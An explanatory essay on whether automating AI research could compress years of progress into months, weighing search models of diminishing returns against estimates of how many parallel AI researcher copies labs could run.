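# Recursive self-improvement after human-level AI research: harder improvements, parallel copies and the speed of takeoff

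## The question and the terms needed to state it

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. A modest version is already under way, since AI systems write much of the code that goes into their successors. The dispute is about what happens once a company can run many copies of an AI system that does the work of a strong human AI researcher, at a price comparable to that researcher's pay. Years of AI progress might then arrive in months, or progress might continue at something like its old pace because each further improvement takes more work than the last.

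*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes researchers as divided over whether recursive self-improvement is possible, when it might happen and what risks it carries. Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. "Takeoff", "explosion" and "discontinuity" each have several meanings, so two people can hold the same forecast while only one of them calls it a discontinuity.

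### Good's argument and the step it skips

The argument for a leap goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He only implied that each better machine would design a still better one, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

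Even if the argument's premises are true, they imply only a series of machines, each better than its designer. They don't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He noted that the thesis could fail if a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still improve on its designer, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers found the thesis fairly plausible because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design.

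Good's argument gives no reason for each round of improvement to come sooner than the one before. If each machine is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, capability grows at a constant 10% a year indefinitely. Chalmers credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 argument in which the rounds do get shorter. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an unlimited number of doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says that physical limits would end this process well before that.

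Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if machines took over AI research entirely, progress might not accelerate, because ideas could become harder to find or some other input could run short.

### Software quality and research effort

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and data. More or better chips allow larger training runs (the long computations that turn data into a working model). Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Better data might mean cleaner text, or a set of problems whose answers a computer can check.

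These ingredients feed back into AI research at very different speeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, group algorithms, data, code and research practice together as software. An AI system that finds a better training method can help produce an improved successor, which the company can put to work on the next method almost immediately. A better chip design helps only after factories and data centres have been built, which takes years. Arguments about what happens within months are therefore mostly about software, and the standard thought experiment holds the stock of chips fixed.

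Software quality, written A, is how much a fixed stock of chips can achieve with current algorithms, data and code. Doubling A is like doubling the chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple measure of A based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. The measure is narrow because it tracks only how much faster developers can reproduce an existing capability. Software improvements also allow systems to do things that no earlier system could do with any amount of compute, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a single number should weigh the two kinds of gain.

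Research effort, written E, is the total work that people and AI systems put into better AI software, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers, plus AI systems that do the work of another 500, has an E of 1,500. This measure assumes that researchers' contributions can be added together. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard growth model then implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible. The objection is weaker when every copy of an AI system is as good as a strong researcher, but it regains its force if the system is strong at parts of the job and weak at others, since a thousand copies then share the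 same weakness.

### Three things that can jump

A claim that human-level AI research brings a "discontinuity" might refer to research effort, to the pace of progress or to capability itself.

Research effort, E, can jump from one value to another with almost nothing in between. A company might finish testing a model on Monday with 1,000 people on its research staff, and by Tuesday have the equivalent of 100,000 by running copies of the model. The pace of progress, meaning the growth rate of A, may jump on the same day, though by less than a hundredfold if the copies duplicate one another's work. A jump in capability would be stranger, because what the best system can do would have to go from one level to a far higher one without passing through the levels between them.

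A sudden jump in effort makes capability grow faster, but capability itself does not jump. Suppose A stands at 100 and has been doubling once a year. Overnight the pace rises tenfold, so that A now doubles about every five weeks. The next day A is about 102. After a week it is 114, after a month 178, and after about five weeks 200, which would have taken a year at the old pace. By the end of the year it exceeds 100,000. A grows by about 2% a day after the change, so its curve steepens sharply on the first day but has no break.

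Progress that is smooth inside the company can look like a jump to people who see only its released models. If releases come six months apart and progress is ten times faster than before, each release reflects what would earlier have been five years of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that such an acceleration could occur inside AI laboratories before the economy makes much use of the resulting systems. The company itself would see a jump only if a single discovery were worth many doublings at once, and adding researchers does not guarantee such a discovery.

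"Takeoff" usually refers to the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited in the same review, classified takeoffs by clock time: a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Current writing on AI research is mostly about something less extreme than his fast takeoff. Here, fast takeoff means that years of AI progress at the earlier pace are compressed into months or less, which is close to how Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Many such cases would be only moderate by Bostrom's classification. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses.

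### A one-time speed-up and a pace that keeps rising

After a tenfold jump, the pace could hold steady, rise further or fall. Suppose again that A used to double once a year and that the first doubling after the jump takes 5.2 weeks. Every later doubling might take just as long. Each might instead take 20% less time than the one before, because better software keeps enlarging the AI workforce, or 20% more, because improvements keep getting harder to find. The percentages are illustrative.

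| Doublings of A since the jump | Old pace | Tenfold, then rising | Tenfold, then constant | Tenfold, then fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 156 weeks | 13 weeks | 16 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 10 | 520 weeks | 23 weeks | 52 weeks | 135 weeks |

After three doublings, the cases are hard to tell apart, and all of them count as a fast takeoff because they produce three years of progress in under five months. Only the rising case is a self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human staff or computing power. By the tenth doubling, the gap between the cases is enormous. Yet even the fading case has produced ten years of progress in about two and a half years, and it takes roughly thirteen doublings to slow to the old pace. Progress could therefore be very fast for a few years even if the acceleration is not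 self-sustaining.

Pace here means relative growth, measured in doublings per year. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a larger amount each year, but its pace is constant. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad stresses this distinction and adds that a rising pace must last through many orders of magnitude of growth to produce machines far more capable than people. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect a plateau of around 11 billion.

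A speed-up can also be temporary. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI system that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it clears them quickly, and the harvest then slows until someone brings a taller robot.

### What it takes to match a strong researcher

The dispute assumes an AI system that "matches a strong researcher", which could mean matching the researcher at one task or at the whole job. The job includes choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, interpreting the results and deciding what to drop. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and a system does it instantly, the researcher's output at most doubles, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the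 economist Benjamin Jones therefore treats AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks.

Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people. A company could reach this point and still employ people because of regulation or slow organisational change, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability" from automation. Much of the theory assumes full automation because it simplifies the maths. If the number of chips is fixed, software alone then determines the size of the AI workforce. But in Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even if people always do some of the tasks, as long as the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough and the output from each chip rises fast enough.

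Price matters because it determines how many copies of an AI system can run. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and an AI system as good as any of them. If the system is so expensive to run that the laboratory's chips support only 50 copies, research effort rises by 5%. If the same chips support a million copies of an equally capable system, it rises about a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, but their estimate depends on the assumption that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones.

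Thinking speed and the number of copies affect research differently. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person can finish ten months of human reasoning in one month, but ten systems at human speed cannot if each step depends on the previous one. Neither faster thinking nor more copies shortens an experiment that needs three weeks of computing time.

### The two arguments

The argument for a leap starts from how easily software can be copied. It takes decades to produce a strong human researcher, whereas a company that has trained one AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Those copies improve the software, which lets the same chips run more copies and makes each copy better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked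 a tenth as fast, so a large increase in their number or speed could plausibly accelerate progress a great deal.

The opposing argument treats self-improvement as a search through possible programs. Researchers can find each improvement only once, and they tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. What remains tends to be rarer, smaller or harder to find, which we can call the thinning of the search space. AI systems doing research start with the same remaining improvements as their human predecessors and use them up faster. On this view, their extra effort at most keeps the pace of progress steady. Economists express the balance between workforce and difficulty as a ratio, r. After full automation,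 progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

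## Self-improvement as a search in which each gain makes the next harder

A program is one of an enormous number of possible arrangements of symbols. A text of only 100 characters, drawn from a set of 100 symbols, can take 10^200 forms, and almost none of them do anything useful. The code and settings that produce a modern AI system are far longer, so researchers will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

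In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) describes innovation as exploring a landscape where nobody knows a point's value until someone tries it. In AI research, a point is a complete recipe for building a model, and its value is how much the recipe achieves with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers propose a change, test it, and keep it only if the resulting recipe beats the best so far.

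In the simplest version of this picture, every test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so earlier results don't help in choosing what to test next. Cunningham calls this a random landscape. Real research has more structure, but the simple version gives exact answers and shows which assumptions the thinning argument needs.

### How often an idea beats the best so far

Take a series of test results, no two of them equal. The tenth result sets a record if it is the highest of the first ten. Any of the ten is equally likely to be the highest, so the tenth sets a record with probability 1/10. The hundredth does so with probability 1/100, and the k-th with probability 1/k. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore

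1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A thousand draws yield about 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand yield about 9.8. Ten times as many draws always add about 2.3 records, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This holds whether the ideas in the drum are mostly good or mostly bad, since only their ranking matters.

The waits between records get longer in the same way. After n draws, the next n have an even chance of containing no record. A field that has tested 10,000 ideas may well have to test another 10,000 before one beats its current best.

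Suppose a laboratory has made those 10,000 draws at a rate of 1,000 a year, and copies of an AI researcher raise the rate to 100,000 a year. The laboratory could expect about 0.1 records in the next year at the old rate, but with the copies it can expect 2.4, about 25 times as many. If the number of copies stays the same, the expected number of records falls to 0.65 in the second year and 0.39 in the third. After about ten years, records come no more often than they did before the copies arrived.

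To keep records coming at a steady rate, a field has to multiply its total number of draws by the same factor every year. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses a search model of this kind to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades in which research employment in the United States grew sixfold. In the model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and a breakthrough leads to a patent. Breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, so a growing research workforce can keep producing the same number of them each year.

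### How large the records are

If each record were an enormous improvement, the rarity of records would not matter much. The size of the improvement depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become scarcer as their value rises.

With a Pareto tail, the share of ideas worth more than x is x^(−α). If α is 2, one idea in 100 is worth more than 10, and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The best of n ideas should be worth about the value that one idea in n exceeds. Setting x^(−α) equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). With an exponential tail, the share of ideas worth more than x is e^(−x), and the same step gives x = ln n. Idea values could also have a ceiling. The table compares the three cases, and its last column shows a ceiling with values spread evenly between 0 and 10.

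| Draws | Expected records | Best value, Pareto tail (α = 2) | Best value, exponential tail | Best value, ceiling at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 10 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 100 | 9.2 | 9.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 9.99999 |

The number of records is the same in every case, but the size of the records differs. With the Pareto tail, a typical record is about 65% better than the one it replaces, regardless of the old record's level. With the exponential tail, a record adds one point on average, which is a 20% gain on a record of 5 and a 2% gain on a record of 50. With the ceiling, each record closes about half of the remaining gap.

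The Pareto case leads directly to a growth equation. Let A be the value of the best recipe so far, and let research effort E be the number of draws per unit of time. Since A = n^(1/α), one more draw raises A by (1/α) × n^(1/α − 1). Because n = A^α, this equals (1/α) × A^(1−α), and so

dA/dt = (1/α) × A^(1−α) × E.

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of (1/α) × A^(−α) × E. A 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by about α%, so in this kind of search α is the difficulty exponent β. To double A, researchers must multiply their total number of draws by 2^α, which is 4 if α is 2 but about 1.4 if α is 0.5.

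No constant exponent describes the exponential case, because each doubling of A requires squaring the number of draws, from a thousand to a million and then from a million to a trillion. Even if the research workforce grows in proportion to A, or to any fixed power of A, the thinning of better draws eventually outweighs the added researchers. This is why the economist Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), describes a Pareto tail as essential to Kortum's approach.

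So the argument from search implies that self-improvement fizzles out if the tail is exponential or has a ceiling, but it doesn't settle the question if the tail is Pareto.

There is little direct evidence about which tail AI research faces. Cunningham cites a 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, who found almost no progress in nearly half of the algorithm families they examined, but in 14% of the families, improvements were orders of magnitude larger than those from better hardware. Some problems have known limits. Methods for sending data over noisy channels, for example, are already very close to the theoretical maximum. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for a program that does AI research.

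The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that ideas measured by benchmark score have an exponential tail, and that each extra point is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Measured in chips, the same ideas have a Pareto tail, because raising a fixed number to the power of an exponentially distributed quantity gives a Pareto-distributed one. This matters for Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He infers this from findings that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He may be right if intelligence means something like a chess rating, but A is measured in chips, which determine how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run. A can therefore grow steadily even while gains in rating shrink.

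### Why machines would face the same thinning

Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find for any researcher, not only for people, who forget things, specialise narrowly and retire. He calls this thinning "a feature of problems, not agents", since the easiest ideas are found first, whoever is searching. In drug development, for example, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He grants that some of the difficulty is human. Researchers need years to absorb what their field already knows, and longer as the field grows, while an AI system can hold far more knowledge.

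The argument is stronger when self-improvement takes many rounds. If each doubling of A takes 20% more work than the one before, the tenth doubling takes about five times as much work as the first, and the thirtieth about 200 times as much. Thorstad uses this to answer Chalmers, who defended the proportionality thesis by pointing to the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. His case may show that a little more design ability once led to much better designs, but it can't show that this remains true after many rounds of improvement.

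Thorstad makes a similar reply to Bostrom, who expressed the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might fall just after the first human-level system appears. If that system were a computer emulation of a human brain, for example, engineers could quickly simplify it and copy other brains. Thorstad accepts that such gains might come quickly but sees no reason to expect them to last. He notes that Bostrom also expected improvements to emulations to bring diminishing returns before long.

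The weak point in this argument is that most people who expect an acceleration already accept that improvements get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that growth models by Tom Davidson and David Roodman assume this. Falling output per researcher slows progress only if the number of researchers doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. In the example above, each doubling takes 20% more work. If each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce grows faster than the work required, and the doublings come faster. Thorstad's evidence shows that improvements get harder, but whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder they get relative to the growth in researchers.

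He is also arguing against something more extreme than a fast takeoff, a rising pace sustained over many orders of magnitude. He allows that thinning may not be a severe obstacle to "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A fast takeoff could be such a jump. The hyperbolic growth he criticises approaches infinity at a fixed date, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes faster-than-exponential growth that does not.

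The software engineer Steve Newman reaches a more cautious conclusion in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new. He imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The savings could fund more research, but they would take more than sixteen years to cover the original $5 million. A feedback loop can therefore exist and still return less than was put into it. Newman's other examples are teachers, who train the next generation of teachers, and chips, which run the software for designing better chips, but neither loop has produced runaway improvement.

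These examples show that a loop of improvement need not explode. They are little help in judging whether each advance in AI adds enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and Newman didn't claim to know. He roughly estimated that full automation would multiply the research workforce by about 100. He thought the pace of progress might then double for several years, or the extra workers might only sustain the existing pace a little longer. Besides the growing difficulty of finding improvements, he cited two other obstacles, a shortage of computing power for experiments and a lack of training data written by anyone more capable than people.

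### When AI systems can reach only some of the improvements

Newman said that AI systems were still doing routine coding, and that work on training algorithms would be a sign of something bigger. AI systems have since done such work. Cunningham and Shetty list several examples, including Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini models by 23%. They also find that the agents' improvements tend to be shallow. On one benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library, a trick any experienced engineer would know.

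Such agents correspond to the robots in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, which can reach only a share h of the apples, while people can reach them all. The fraction of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−H−R) + (1 − h) × e^(−H),

where H and R are the picking effort of people and robots, each weighted by speed. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only people can. Suppose that h is 0.6. On an untouched tree, robots working without limit remove 60% of the apples and then stop. If people have already picked the tree down to 37% of its apples, unlimited robot work brings it down to 15%. The robots contribute less this time, but the tree ends up barer than the robots alone could ever have left it.

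A laboratory that spends its money well will use AI agents first, because they are cheaper, and return to human researchers once the easy improvements are nearly exhausted. The researchers then find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per unit of effort as before. Each new model therefore brings a burst of progress followed by a return to the old pace. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, one burst is worth between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem, though they call their reading of the evidence very loose. Running the same agent twice does not double the gain, because the first run has already made the easy improvements.

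Recursive self-improvement requires the robot to grow taller by eating the apples. Suppose the latest robot reaches 10 centimetres higher than its predecessor and finds 50 new apples there. If every apple makes the next robot 3 millimetres taller, that robot gains 15 centimetres, and the steps get larger. With only 25 new apples, it would gain 7.5 centimetres, and the steps would get smaller. Improvement sustains itself without human work only where apples are dense enough just above the current robot's reach. Cunningham and Shetty restate this condition in terms of an agent's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. Each doubling of the time horizon would have to lengthen the next generation's time horizon by more than one doubling.

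They suspect that the density varies across AI research. Changes to prompts, or to the software around a model, take little time and money to test, so agents can improve them by trial and error. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, finding out whether a change works at full scale takes much longer and costs more. They guess that most of the remaining improvements there are hard to reach. These are informed guesses, and they call the dynamic version of the model "just a proof of concept".

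The growth equation summarizes the state of research in a single number, A, whereas in the apple model it also matters which improvements have already been found. Two laboratories with equally good software can offer an agent very different prospects if only one of them has already picked its low branches. That makes it risky to predict what agents will add from what the same amount of human work added in the past. The model is less informative about an AI system that matches a strong researcher at the whole job, because such a robot is as tall as a person and faces only the ordinary thinning of the apples. The limit on reach matters most for a system that companies call human-level because it does most of the job.

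### New paradigms

The search described so far covers a fixed set of possible discoveries. But research sometimes opens up an area that nobody had searched before, as the shift from hand-written rules to neural networks did, and easy discoveries become plentiful again.

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulated self-improvement as a search through possible programs. It used 14 search spaces, each a grid with one to eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Each point was a possible program, and its height, set by an algorithm for drawing artificial mountain ranges, represented that program's intelligence. The program began at a random point and took 2,048 steps. At each step its resources grew by 0.1%, it moved to the best neighbouring point if that was higher, and it then searched a surrounding block and moved to the highest point there. Smarter programs searched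 larger blocks, with the number of points rising roughly with the square of the program's intelligence.

In nine of the 14 runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and one of the jumps was about sixteenfold. The other five runs, which had no such jumps, took place in the five smallest spaces. A program could stay on a local peak for a long time while its search radius slowly widened, until a higher peak came within range. niplav offers the model as an argument for discontinuities because its gradual search produced abrupt gains.

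The same simulation does not support endless acceleration. A finite grid has a highest point, and a program that reaches it can improve only through outside growth in resources. In one run the program climbed from a height of 11 to 246 in three steps and stayed there. niplav also acknowledges that each space was run only once, that the terrain algorithm was chosen for its realistic-looking mountains, and that the heights probably lie much closer together than the abilities of real programs do. If the terrain had consisted of isolated spikes instead of mountain ranges, the program would have had no slopes to climb. The simulation shows that a structured space can produce jumps, but it doesn't show whether the space of AI programs has that structure.

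The long-run effect of new paradigms depends on how they arrive. Suppose one breakthrough makes every untried idea ten times as valuable. Researchers then make faster progress until A is about ten times what it would have been. After that, thinning resumes with the same exponent α, because the breakthrough scaled up the whole distribution of ideas without changing the shape of its tail.

Difficulty rises more slowly if progress also improves the untried ideas. Suppose that each 1% rise in A makes all of them φ% more valuable. With a Pareto tail, the chance that a draw beats the current best is then proportional to A^(−α(1−φ)), so the difficulty exponent falls from α to α(1 − φ). If α is 2 and φ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 instead of 2. If φ is 1, the untried ideas improve as fast as the best existing one, and finding a better one gets no harder. Cunningham notes that Kortum's own model includes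 an effect of this sort, in which existing knowledge makes new ideas more productive.

People who think each improvement makes the next harder to find can answer that researchers also have to search for paradigms, and may find the easiest ones first. Newman expects AI to follow a series of S-curves, each with rapid growth and then a plateau. Whether the series speeds up depends on how soon each curve follows the last, and AI has had too few paradigm shifts for anyone to estimate that with confidence.

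### Combining old ideas

Another objection is that discoveries create more discoveries, because researchers can combine them. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of "recombinant growth" on this idea in 1998. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, so every new ingredient doubles the number. Jones remarks that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. On this view, new possibilities appear faster than researchers can use them up.

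Jones found that combining ingredients could make the Pareto tail unnecessary. With an exponential tail, the best of n draws is about ln n. If researchers could examine all 2^N recipes that N ingredients allow, the best would be worth about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. Quality would then rise in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grew exponentially, quality would too. This growth is possible even with a thin tail because the number of draws increases so fast.

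Testing all the recipes is the hard part. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and forty make about a trillion. In this example, doubling the quality of the best recipe takes a million times as many tests. Weitzman pointed out that when possible ideas multiply explosively, the ability to process them becomes the limit. Combining ideas supplies more candidates, but a laboratory that can test only 100,000 a year still makes only 100,000 draws a year. Combination weakens thinning only if somebody can tell which combinations are worth testing.

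### Choosing better candidates

The remaining objection, and the one most relevant to AI, is that real researchers have theories, and a better researcher presumably wastes fewer tests. Cunningham points out that if search were blind, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer (the design behind current language models).

How much intelligence helps depends on the landscape. In a random landscape, it helps only in keeping track of what people have already tried. If only nearby points resemble one another, a simple rule for extrapolating from past results achieves most of what any searcher could. But if the whole landscape has deep structure, an intelligent searcher can use results from one region to predict values in another, much as Newtonian mechanics lets engineers assess a bridge before anyone builds it. Cunningham puts discovering new species in the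 first group, and protein folding and optimising algorithms in the last. He gives these as examples and doesn't measure the landscapes, and the essay is still a draft.

A small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Cunningham and Shetty describe, suggests that improving a training program is not a blind search. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to code that trains a small language model, and about 20 of them worked and could be combined. If the attempts were independent draws, we would expect only about seven to beat all earlier ones, and fewer here because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. The agent did better because it kept modifying the best version so far. Together, the changes made training only about 11% more efficient, or roughly half a percent each.

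In the growth equation, better judgement about which ideas to test acts like a one-time increase in the number of researchers. Suppose that an AI system can pick out the best 1% of ideas before anyone tests them. Each test is then equivalent to 100 random draws, as if the laboratory had hired 100 times as many researchers. This raises the best result tenfold if the tail is Pareto with α equal to 2, and by 4.6 points if the tail is exponential. The tail itself doesn't change, so later doublings are as hard as before.

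Judgement that keeps improving has a larger effect. If better software also makes AI researchers better at choosing what to test, so that a test is worth A^k blind draws, the difficulty exponent falls from α to α − k. If k is larger than α, each gain makes the next one easier. Growth models usually count this improvement as a rise in research effort, treating a researcher with better judgement as several ordinary ones. Either method works, but a forecast that both raises E and lowers β for the same improvement counts it twice.

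The quantity k is close to the test of recursive self-improvement that Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Sunehag asks whether each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Earlier work can reduce the work needed later. A chess engine with a stored table of solved endgames no longer has to calculate them, although building the table took a great deal of computation. Similarly, an AI system that learns general lessons from thousands of failed experiments might need fewer experiments to find the next improvement.

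By Sunehag's criterion, accelerating progress is not necessarily recursive self-improvement. Each comparable advance might take more work than the last, while the amount of work done each month grows even faster because companies run more machines and share results better. Progress would then accelerate for as long as companies could keep adding effort, even though the remaining improvements were becoming sparser.

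## What many copies of one researcher would add

Training an AI researcher is expensive, but the company pays for it only once, so additional copies are cheap. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a system whose training takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Running it takes about as much computation per second of thought as the brain does.

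The argument for a leap builds on this imbalance. If each copy adds as much as one more researcher adds today, a workforce a thousand times larger makes progress a thousand times faster from its first day. The claim about the size of the workforce holds up fairly well, but progress wouldn't speed up in proportion, and much of the disagreement about the first jump is over how far it would fall short of a thousandfold.

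### Counting the copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To estimate the size of an AI workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The workforce is therefore

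10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the tokens per researcher-day to be about ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 × 10^6 to 2 × 10^8. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. OpenAI's chips for running models could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day, and the number of messages ChatGPT sends implied about 20 trillion, which is within that range.

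The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model's token is worth as much as a person's, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same chips could run only 2.4 to 24 million. An older method, which compares a company's computing power with an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

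All the token-based figures come from tasks that existing models could attempt. Chan and colleagues use a benchmark figure for how much the models wrote in the time allowed, but a system might need to write far more to match a strong researcher. The assumption that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than present ones may also be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland think the first such systems might depend on very long reasoning, in which case a company would start with fewer and slower copies, though they expect costs to fall quickly.

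At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, a researcher-day of 5 × 10^5 tokens costs $5. If an expert-level system cost 100 times as much, or $500 a day, the same chips would support 200,000 copies. At $5,000 a day, which is more than most researchers earn, they would support 20,000. So even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, a company would still have several times as many copies as it now has researchers.

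Companies currently use these chips to serve paying customers. A company that gave only a tenth of them to research would have 2 million copies on the central estimate instead of 20 million.

### From one more researcher to a million

Marginal productivity is the extra progress gained by adding one more researcher to those already at work. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, it is the progress the 1,001st would add, and we can infer very little from it about how much the millionth would add.

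The returns to parallel effort, λ, are the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the workforce grows by 1%. As long as λ stays constant, multiplying the workforce by m multiplies the pace by m^λ.

| Rise in research effort | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 times | 32 times | 8 times |
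| 10,000-fold | 10,000 times | 100 times | 16 times |

After a thousandfold rise in effort, progress that used to take a year would take about nine hours if λ is 1, eleven days if it is 0.5, and six and a half weeks if it is 0.3.

When λ is below 1, multiplying what one extra researcher would add today by the number of copies overestimates their combined effect. Suppose that λ is 0.5, so that the pace of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and that the laboratory has 1,000 of them. One more raises the pace by about 0.05%. Multiplying that by 999,000 extra copies gives progress 500 times faster, but the correct figure is 32, because each new researcher adds less than the one before. With a million researchers at work, another adds only about a thirtieth of what the 1,001st added.

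A low λ also makes the exact number of copies less important. Chan and colleagues give a range for the workforce that spans a factor of 100. If λ is 1, the pace of progress is uncertain by the same factor, but if λ is 0.3, it is uncertain by only a factor of four.

Nobody has measured λ for a workforce of this size, and guesses vary widely. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that ten times as many researchers might increase the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency tenfold (which it considers unlikely), double it, or raise it by only 20%. These outcomes correspond roughly to a λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for an increase from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for an increase from 4,000 to 200,000.

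Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, expect automation to turn a few hundred software researchers into the equivalent of millions. Yet they report estimates of only a 2- to 20-fold initial speed-up, which they call very speculative. If effort rises 10,000-fold, these estimates imply a λ between about 0.08 and 0.33. Scarce computing power for experiments may partly explain why the speed-up is so much smaller than the rise in effort.

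Estimates of λ from past data can be much higher. Those that Chan and colleagues use in their model of later progress average 1.4, which would mean that a thousandfold rise in effort makes progress about 16,000 times faster. They don't apply this value to the first jump, and they warn that such models may fail for very large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested the models mainly on growth rates of a few per cent a year.

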